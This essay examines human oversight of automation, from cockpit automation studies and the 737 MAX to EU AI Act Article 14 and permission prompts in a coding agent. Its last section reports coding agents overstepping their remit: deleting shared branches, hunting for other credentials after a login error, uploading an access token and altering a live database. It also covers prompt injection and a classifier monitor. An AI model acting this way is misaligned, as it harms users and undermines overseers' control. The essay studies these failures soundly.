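The FAA's review team included specialists from the FAA, NASA and the European aviation authorities, with academic advisers. Its 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, covered airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The team read accident and incident reports, pilots' confidential reports and published research, and questioned manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions, but ran no experiments.

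To judge whether a design feature was safe, the team looked at accidents and also at their precursors, such as mistakes that crews catch in time or features that trainees repeatedly find difficult. The team often heard that a feature must be safe because it had never caused an accident, but rejected this argument because accidents are rare and usually have many precursors.

Concern about mode awareness came up for every aircraft in the study. Pilots also disagreed about whether to turn automation on or off in an unusual situation and how much of it to use, so manufacturers could not safely assume that crews would use it as intended. The team traced these weaknesses to the whole system of design, training and regulation, and warned that fixing only one part could make flying less safe.

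This method is good for finding hazards but poor for measuring them. People who file reports or talk to a safety review mostly describe what went wrong, so the review could establish that mode confusion was widespread but not how often it happened. The team accepted that the automated aircraft generally had a better safety record than the aircraft they replaced.

The review made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament. One was that airline manuals should give examples of when to engage the autopilot, when to disengage it and when to use a mode with less authority, and should explain when the autopilot changes mode by itself. The review also recommended standard positions for important switches, a check of every airliner's autopilot for dangerous manoeuvres, and training in unexpected events.

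The existing rules for certifying (approving) a new design covered human performance mainly in terms of workload. The team's most far-reaching recommendation was that regulators also examine which errors a cockpit design was likely to cause and what their consequences would be. The FAA issued guidance first and did not propose a rule on design-related crew errors until 2011.

By 2006, the FAA and the industry had acknowledged improvements in design and training and started a study to update the review (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of regulators and industry, published the resulting report, with 29 findings and 18 recommendations. It found that crews still confused autopilot modes and made errors programming the flight management system.

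### Billings's principles

Some of what the review asked for was already in the 1991 NASA report by Billings, which proposed a philosophy of "human-centered automation". It starts from the premise that the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight, and concludes that the pilot must therefore be in command. The other principles say what command requires:

- The pilot must be involved in the flight and informed about it.
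- The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, so the automation must be predictable.
- The automation must also monitor the pilot.
- The pilot and the automation must each know what the other intends to do.

At Nagoya the captain was formally in command but didn't know the stabilizer's position, and the autopilot had no way to detect that the first officer was trying to land.

Billings also lists attributes such automation should have, including simplicity, flexibility, error resistance and error tolerance. An error-resistant system makes mistakes harder to commit, and an error-tolerant one limits the harm from those that still happen. Some of these attributes conflict. Adding modes, for example, makes a system more flexible but less simple. The 737-300's five ways to change altitude suggest that designers tended to favor flexibility over simplicity.

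The principle that automation should monitor the pilot carries a risk, because pilots can come to depend on the monitoring. Billings describes crews at Detroit and Dallas who took off, or tried to, without the correct wing settings. They should have checked the settings themselves, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission did not work. Manufacturers had added such warnings to back up the crew's own checks, but after years of reliable service some crews were using them as their main protection.

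The principles are incomplete as guidance for a designer because they don't specify how much information is enough or how involved a pilot has to be. They are more useful for finding faults in a particular design.

### Training at Continental Airlines

Airlines could not redesign their aircraft, so they changed procedures and training. Many now have pilots read each mode change aloud from the display, which makes one pilot look at it and gives the other a chance to object. Airlines also wrote policies on when to use less automation, and divided the work more explicitly between the pilot who flies and the one who monitors.

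Wiener and colleagues followed these changes at Continental Airlines from 1993 to 1997, while the airline introduced the Boeing 757. Of the 150 pilots who volunteered for the study, 99 completed all three questionnaires, on the first day of training, three or four months after it, and after about a year of regular airline flying. The researchers also interviewed pilots and instructors, sat in on classes and observed flights.

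The airline modelled its automation course on one at Delta Air Lines. Delta had suffered a series of embarrassing incidents in 1987, including one in which a crew accidentally shut down both engines of a Boeing 767 shortly after takeoff. Delta's course taught the general benefits and hazards of automation before pilots learned the details of their aircraft. Pilots at Continental and elsewhere liked discussing accidents, but many wanted to get on with learning the aircraft and passing the oral examination. Managers worried about the cost, and one airline cut its course from a day to two hours.

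Instructors also taught the difference between selecting a mode and the autopilot entering it. One compared the autopilot's control panel to a waitress who takes an order, and the mode display to the table, where a diner has to look to see whether the right dish has arrived.

Continental's written policy was for pilots to match the level of automation to the situation: "If automation helps, use it. If it hinders, go back to basics." A company committee had proposed a more concrete policy with four levels, from hand flying on basic instruments to full use of the flight management system, but the airline never adopted that format. The written policy allowed pilots to switch off the computer, which is valuable in a company that might otherwise expect full automation. But pilots still had to judge for themselves when automation had begun to hinder, which is the hard part. The FAA had asked for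 examples in its review, but the policy didn't resolve this difficulty.

Continental also renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", so that the title described a duty. Wiener and colleagues recommended that other airlines do the same. They also proposed that a pilot handing over the flight computer say "your FMC", just as pilots announce a transfer of the controls, and that airlines move company business out of busy phases of flight. On test flights, they wanted examiners to let crews choose how much automation to use, because examiners can't assess that choice, the one most worth examining, if crews are required to use all of it.

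The pilots praised the training highly, and almost none failed it. Their accounts of errors give a less comfortable picture. The second and third questionnaires asked them to describe an error with the automation that they had made or seen:

| Type of error | After 3 to 4 months | After about a year |
|---|---|---|
| Programming the computer or autopilot panel | 29 | 23 |
| Managing height and speed | 16 | 8 |
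| Over-reliance, surprise or lost awareness | 8 | 15 |
| Leaving out a step or doing it in the wrong order | 6 | 13 |
| Confusion about modes | 9 | 5 |
| All 12 categories | 112 | 97 |

Wiener and colleagues expected programming errors to decline with experience, but noted that they hardly did. They also noted that pilots moved from being surprised by the automation towards depending on it too much. One pilot described flying with a broken autothrottle at 41,000 feet. The aircraft lost speed in turbulent air, and the crew noticed only when the autopilot disconnected. The pilot admitted to having largely stopped watching the readings that the autothrottle normally managed.

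These numbers are counts of stories, and a pilot who had seen five errors might describe only one. Each category has so few stories that most of the changes could be due to chance. The study also had no comparison group of pilots with different training, so it can't show whether Continental's course prevented errors. It does show that pilots can be very satisfied with their training and still have plenty of errors to report a year later.

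### What accident rates can show

If the reforms worked, accident statistics might show it. In 1996, the FAA's team found that the accident rate for the world's airline jets had stayed at two to three per million departures for 20 years, while annual departures had almost doubled to more than 15 million. Newer types had lower accident rates than older ones. In Boeing's yearly accident summaries, the 737-300 and its sister models have a fatal accident rate well under half that of the original 737s, and the next generation's rate is lower still. Airbus, which sorts all jets into four generations by cockpit technology, reports the same downward trend.

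These comparisons favour the automated aircraft, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from better supervision. Newer aircraft also have better engines and warning systems. Billings reports that crashes into terrain fell sharply after the United States required ground proximity warnings in 1975, years before the glass cockpit. Old aircraft also tend to end up with poorer airlines, at airports with less equipment. Training, procedures and displays all changed over the same years, so comparing one generation with the next can't separate their effects.

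Even a careful comparison of airlines might not show whether training prevents accidents. Suppose an airline makes 400,000 flights a year and has 2.5 accidents per million flights, or ten in a decade. A new training course that prevents one accident in five would reduce this to eight. But an airline that changed nothing would have eight or fewer in about a third of decades by chance. The FAA's team made the same point without a calculation, and warned that financial concerns tend to prevail because a course's benefit is much harder to measure than its cost.

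### Which skills fade

Bainbridge had predicted that operators who only monitor would lose the skills they need to take over. Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They graded 16 airline pilots as they flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on, and asked them what they were thinking about.

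The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

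Bainbridge therefore seems to have been more right about the loss of knowledge than about the loss of handling skill. The usual remedy of switching off the autopilot for ten minutes doesn't help pilots practise the navigation skills that had faded if they leave the map on. Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, so some may never have been good at navigating without a map.

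In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the system in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

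A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational. The two periods involved different patients, and some other change at the centres could have lowered the figure. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first.

Three months is also a short time for losing a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the ability to spot growths but got used to a screen that prompted them, and so searched less actively when it didn't. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and easier to reverse. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing the same doctors some months after taking the system away.

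### The Boeing 737 MAX

Training and practice help only with automation that pilots know about. The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, relied on one sensor at a time, and could activate repeatedly.

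Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. Boeing reasoned that a false activation would look like a runaway stabilizer, a fault pilots already knew how to stop by switching off the stabilizer's electric motor. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

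The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not adequately tested its assumption about pilots. Boeing had simulated a false activation, but without the sensor failure that would cause it. On the real flights, that failure also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. The stabilizer's movement was one of several symptoms, and it stopped and started, which does not normally happen with a runaway motor.

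Pulling back on the column didn't help either. On earlier 737s, pulling back stopped the motor from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had to disable this protection for MCAS because MCAS was meant to operate while the pilot was pulling. After Nagoya, regulators had required the A300's autopilot to give way to a pilot who pushed against it. MCAS was not an autopilot, but it left pilots working against the stabilizer in much the same way, and this time there was no warning about it in any manual.

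On the previous evening, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and regained control by switching off the stabilizer motor, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They did not know what had caused the stabilizer to move, so their maintenance record did not explain the problem.

Boeing and the FAA sent out instructions after the crash, so the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had more information when the same thing happened to them in March 2019. However, they had to apply it within a few minutes, amid several alarms, to an aircraft already out of balance. They switched off the stabilizer motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA let the MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare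 two sensors and limited how often it could act. The FAA also required simulator training.

### One pilot in cruise

The off-duty pilot on the Lion Air aircraft is an argument for having more people in the cockpit, but manufacturers have been proposing fewer. Under one proposal for long flights, one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept, for up to two and a half hours at a time. This would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long routes. European rules already allow a pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, with 20 more to wake up properly.

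The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) used interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments, and concluded that nobody could currently show that it would be as safe.

When one pilot flies while the other sleeps, the one flying may fall ill or doze off. In a simulation study, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Cameras and heart monitors are not yet as accurate as a human colleague, and software that checks for odd inputs is no help during a long cruise, when the pilot has no inputs to make. The sleeping pilot may not be ready to take over immediately, since grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The lone pilot also cannot leave the seat, although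 healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours.

The other main difficulty is the loss of cross-checking. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone had to deal with a sick passenger and chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake after the second pilot came back. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace this kind of check.

Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone. But besides double-checking an automated aid, a second pilot can notice that the first has stopped responding, take over some of the work in an emergency, or question a decision that no computer suggested.

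Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they plan to use, so the conclusion partly reflects missing evidence. The experiments were also small, and in one, crews handled an engine fire about as well whether or not one pilot had been resting when it began. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, takes a firmer view, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs and the manufacturers' sales are both at stake.

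EASA accepted the researchers' conclusion. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported in June that the agency wants more research and new technology before it will recommend going ahead. In the meantime, it plans to focus on new cockpit aids for crews of two, including systems that monitor whether pilots are alert. It plans to consider smaller crews only if data from normal flights show that the aids improve safety. Those flights will be a safe place to find faults in the new systems, but the second pilot can catch what the systems miss, so a good record with two pilots will be only indirect evidence of how one would manage alone.

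## Laws that require a human overseer

Aviation regulators wanted evidence before they would let airlines leave one pilot alone in the cockpit during cruise. Lawmakers writing rules for AI, by contrast, have mostly required a person to oversee the system without asking for evidence that the person will catch its errors. A prominent example is Article 14 of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024.

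### What Article 14 requires

The article covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The main duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The aim is to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both.

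The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
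- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

The item on automation bias brings the cockpit research into law in a weak form. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, but not that they catch any particular share of errors. The students in Skitka's research still followed many wrong instructions after learning about the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias. Without such definitions, it is hard to test whether a provider has complied.

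*EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26 also makes deployers responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Checking separately should make the two people more independent than Skitka's pairs were, but the article does not require them to use different evidence. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

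None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly to give companies access to the technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply.

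### Green's two objections

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examines 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven, including the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines the term precisely.

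Green first objects that these policies assume abilities people have not shown. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve every result without thinking. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. In London, police checking matches from a live facial recognition system believed the matches three times as often as the matches were correct. In several parts of the United States, judges have frequently overridden algorithms' advice to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's output, a common remedy, can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

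Some evidence favors human oversight. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. A judge who detains more people than an algorithm recommends may also be considering something the algorithm leaves out, although this would not excuse the racial disparity. The research suggests that lawmakers can't assume oversight will be effective, which is enough for Green's argument, but it doesn't show that effective oversight is impossible.

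The second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but not to let it determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that is not allowed to change a sentence has no use. The ruling can be read more charitably as allowing a score to tip a close case without settling it alone. Even so, the court relied on judges to correct a tool whose accuracy and fairness it doubted.

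Green's other example is the Detroit police, who arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, yet by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose four matches in 100 are correct, and a reviewer accepts all four and rejects 90% of the false ones. The reviewer still accepts about ten false matches, so fewer than a third of the accepted matches are correct. A match could be a lead for further investigation, but even careful review does not make it grounds for an arrest.

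It is harder to show that oversight policies cause governments to adopt bad systems. Green documents courts and agencies citing human discretion when they defend a tool, but he cannot show that they would have rejected the tool without an oversight policy.

### What a person can add besides catching errors

One of the best arguments for these rules is that people need to be able to contest a decision, and an appeal is pointless unless somebody can reverse the result. That argument doesn't depend on a person spotting rare errors in a stream of routine decisions. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give people a right to human intervention if they have been subject to a solely automated decision.

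An appeal also makes the reviewer's job easier. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 loan refusals are wrong, and that half of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 5% of the others. The reviewer receives about 55 appeals, and five of them, or one in 11, concern a real error. A reviewer who checked every refusal would find an error in only one in 100. The applicant can also point out what went wrong. Green replies that relying on appeals puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. In the example, half of the errors never reach the reviewer.

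Another argument for requiring a human overseer is that people know things about a case that the system does not. An algorithm applies rules fixed in advance, but a loan officer may learn from a conversation that an applicant's income fell for a reason that has since passed. HIIG, a German research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The argument holds only if overseers have information the system lacks and time to use it.

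Finally, someone has to answer for a decision, and a machine can't do so in any useful sense. But holding a person responsible is fair only if they had real control over the outcome.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human nearest to an accident can be blamed for it despite having had little control over the automated system involved. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, that person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

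One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank. They inferred it from another tank, which was full, and shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Their actions made the accident worse, and early headlines blamed human error. The poor design of the control room got much less attention, as did the managers' decision to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

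Elish sees the same pattern in a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving Uber test car hit her while a safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, sat at the wheel. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

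The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish notes that these operators had no way of knowing anything was wrong, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Operators are more likely to be blamed if they could see part of the problem and the accident made the news at once.

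Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. The idea also doesn't excuse every operator. The Uber driver was reportedly streaming a television programme. But a company that asks someone to watch a car that nearly always drives itself should expect that person's attention to lapse, so the driver and the company can both be at fault.

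Article 14 gives overseers some protection from blame, because it puts its duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer. But a provider that has supplied a stop button and a warning about automation bias could argue that it did its part and the overseer failed. Green argues that officials should not be blamed for failing at a task nobody had shown they could do.

Companies also create similar roles when no law requires them. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions that Amazon has reportedly required more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. An engineer who must approve more changes than anyone could read is in much the same position as the safety driver.

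### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human overseers stop an AI from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from human resources and half from banking.

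The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI, a "generic" one that took gender and nationality into account and a "fair" one that did not.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from the fair AI, advice from the generic AI, or no advice. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if they chose applicants who did more sums or repaid more. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it favoured.

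The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, reports that the professionals chose the applicant the AI favored only about 55% of the time, even when it graded that applicant two steps above the other.

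Even so, the advice changed who succeeded. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not the bias against Italians. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. A slight influence can have this effect because it is in the same direction every time, whereas the professionals' own preferences differed and partly cancelled out.

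Choosing for themselves also cost the professionals money. The table shows the average result of the applicants they chose, in units repaid for bankers and sums completed for recruiters, and the result if they had always followed the AI:

| Group | Own choices | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, no AI | 109.1 | – |
| Bankers, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Bankers, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
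| Recruiters, no AI | 59.1 | – |
| Recruiters, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Recruiters, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The figures for following the AI are probably too high, because the researchers trained it on the same 528 people and did not test it on others. The results on discrimination don't depend on how accurate the AI was.

These overseers had several of the abilities that Article 14 lists. They knew about the generic AI's bias, could see how it graded each characteristic, and were free to override it, but their decisions were still discriminatory. Article 14 warns only about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals instead showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is good. Training that warns only of automation bias could lead overseers to reject more of a fair system's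 advice and follow their own prejudices.

The experiment doesn't test the other arguments for human oversight. The professionals saw the same information as the AI, so they had no additional context to contribute, and no applicant could appeal. They also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, which was the more accurate of the two. Real employers may create similar pressure. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

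### Evidence before use

Green proposes making the institution, rather than the individual overseer, the main safeguard. A government agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm should be part of a decision. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the technology became. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself, but decisions that call for judgement would exclude any algorithm that is untrustworthy. In the cases between, officials would keep deciding alone unless tests showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

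Those tests would measure how people and the algorithm perform together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must submit a report, and the city council decides after a public meeting.

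Gaudeul and colleagues also want organisations to check the decisions people make with an AI, instead of testing only the AI for bias. They recommend reviewing overrides, telling overseers how their decisions turned out, and giving clearer guidance on when to override. They hope their findings will inform the standards for Article 14, which could require providers to measure how many errors typical overseers catch. Boeing's untested assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS is a strong argument for such a requirement.

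Testing takes time and money, and a laboratory result may not hold in a busy office. Green's default, which leaves officials to decide alone, also needs evidence. The professionals who worked without AI were biased too, and the applicants they chose did no better than applicants picked at random.

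## Approving a coding agent's commands one at a time

Article 14 doesn't specify what an overseer should look at. Programmers who use a coding agent have usually had permission prompts, which ask the user to approve one action while the agent waits for the answer. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published figures on how its users answer these prompts, and in 2026 it reported a test of how often people stop a dangerous command.

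### What the prompts are for

A coding agent asked to fix a bug reads files, edits some of them, runs tests and perhaps downloads extra software. It does much of this by running commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original default setting, which required the user's approval for every file edit and every shell command. Users could refuse a command, approve it once, or tell the program not to ask about that kind of command again.

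Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- It is overeager and goes further than the user wanted.
- It misjudges the effects, for example by treating a shared resource as its own.
- It follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file, an attack known as prompt injection.
- It is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own.

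The company had examples of the first two from its own staff's work. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent ran into a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer for other credentials. In other incidents, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and an agent tried to restructure a live database.

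A user who recognises such a command can stop it, whatever the cause. But a prompt typically shows the command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports involving agents and users' files, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but the script could contain anything, and the prompt doesn't show its contents. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80, the users had switched on a mode that approves everything.

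Even a command the user fully understands can be hard to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action on the screen may not contain the information the user needs. For example, uploading a file may be harmless unless the agent copied customer records into it ten steps earlier. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than almost any other design.

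### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The company took this as a sign that many users click through without reading. It calls the decline in attention after many similar prompts "approval fatigue".

The approval rate alone can't show this, because it depends mainly on how many of the commands are harmless. Suppose five of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 995, or 99.5%. A reviewer who approves 97% has refused 30 commands, which could include all five dangerous ones or none. People also refuse commands for reasons other than danger, such as disagreeing with the agent's approach. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, since users may have become less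 careful or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee who read each request called it exhausting. Another said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

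About three quarters of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it doesn't help with a command like "python3 setup.py", which doesn't look like any of these. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own habits. Their descriptions may be inaccurate, as were those of the pilots who remembered fire indications that never appeared.

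Claude Code's settings provide evidence that doesn't depend on users' memory. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node script, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

A user who clicks "don't ask again" may have decided that a command is safe, or may just want the prompts to stop. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. If a program turns it into a standing rule, an approval the user gave out of fatigue will keep applying to later commands.

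### A dangerous command among the routine ones

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions, and the user sees few prompts. Before making this mode the default for most subscribers, Anthropic tested people by planting dangerous commands, much as the aviation researchers had planted faults in their simulators.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They changed only the text, so approving it did no harm.

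Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Testers also did worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles the one in vigilance experiments, but some of it may reflect which testers were still answering prompts, since those who reached 50 may have been the quickest to click.

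The overall figure of 13.6% therefore depends partly on when the researchers planted the command. If they had always waited until after the fiftieth prompt, the figure would have been closer to 5%.

Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have been used to clicking through approval prompts in their everyday work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment. Shorter sessions would do little about any of these problems.

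### What both of them missed

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

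Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If they had stopped both groups at the same rate, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Some commands probably looked less alarming to both people and the model. A few may also have been less dangerous than the researchers thought.

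Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, while the classifier alone stopped 89.0%. People had to answer every prompt to gain that extra half a percentage point or so. Similarly, the second student in each of Skitka's pairs seldom caught what the first had missed.

The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have flagged (top row of the table). This is a reason for caution about having the classifier flag doubtful commands and leave the decision to the user. People might well treat flagged prompts with more care, because these would be rarer and would carry a warning. But if they answered as the testers did, most of the flagged commands would still run.

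When its classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually sends the refusal back to the agent, which then looks for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in one session.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the result when it was about to switch most subscribers to the classifier. The company has a commercial interest in showing that people can do without the prompts, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask can work for longer.

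The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and research on browser warnings suggests that people are more careful when they do. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an experiment in which 57 people saw a security warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% ignored the warning and carried on, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords. In another study, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory setting had influenced them to ignore a warning. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so a tester in somebody else's practice project may be less careful still.

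Even working on their own code, the testers would probably not have matched the classifier, because its detection rate was six and a half times theirs. If their rate had doubled, they would still have missed almost three quarters of the commands.

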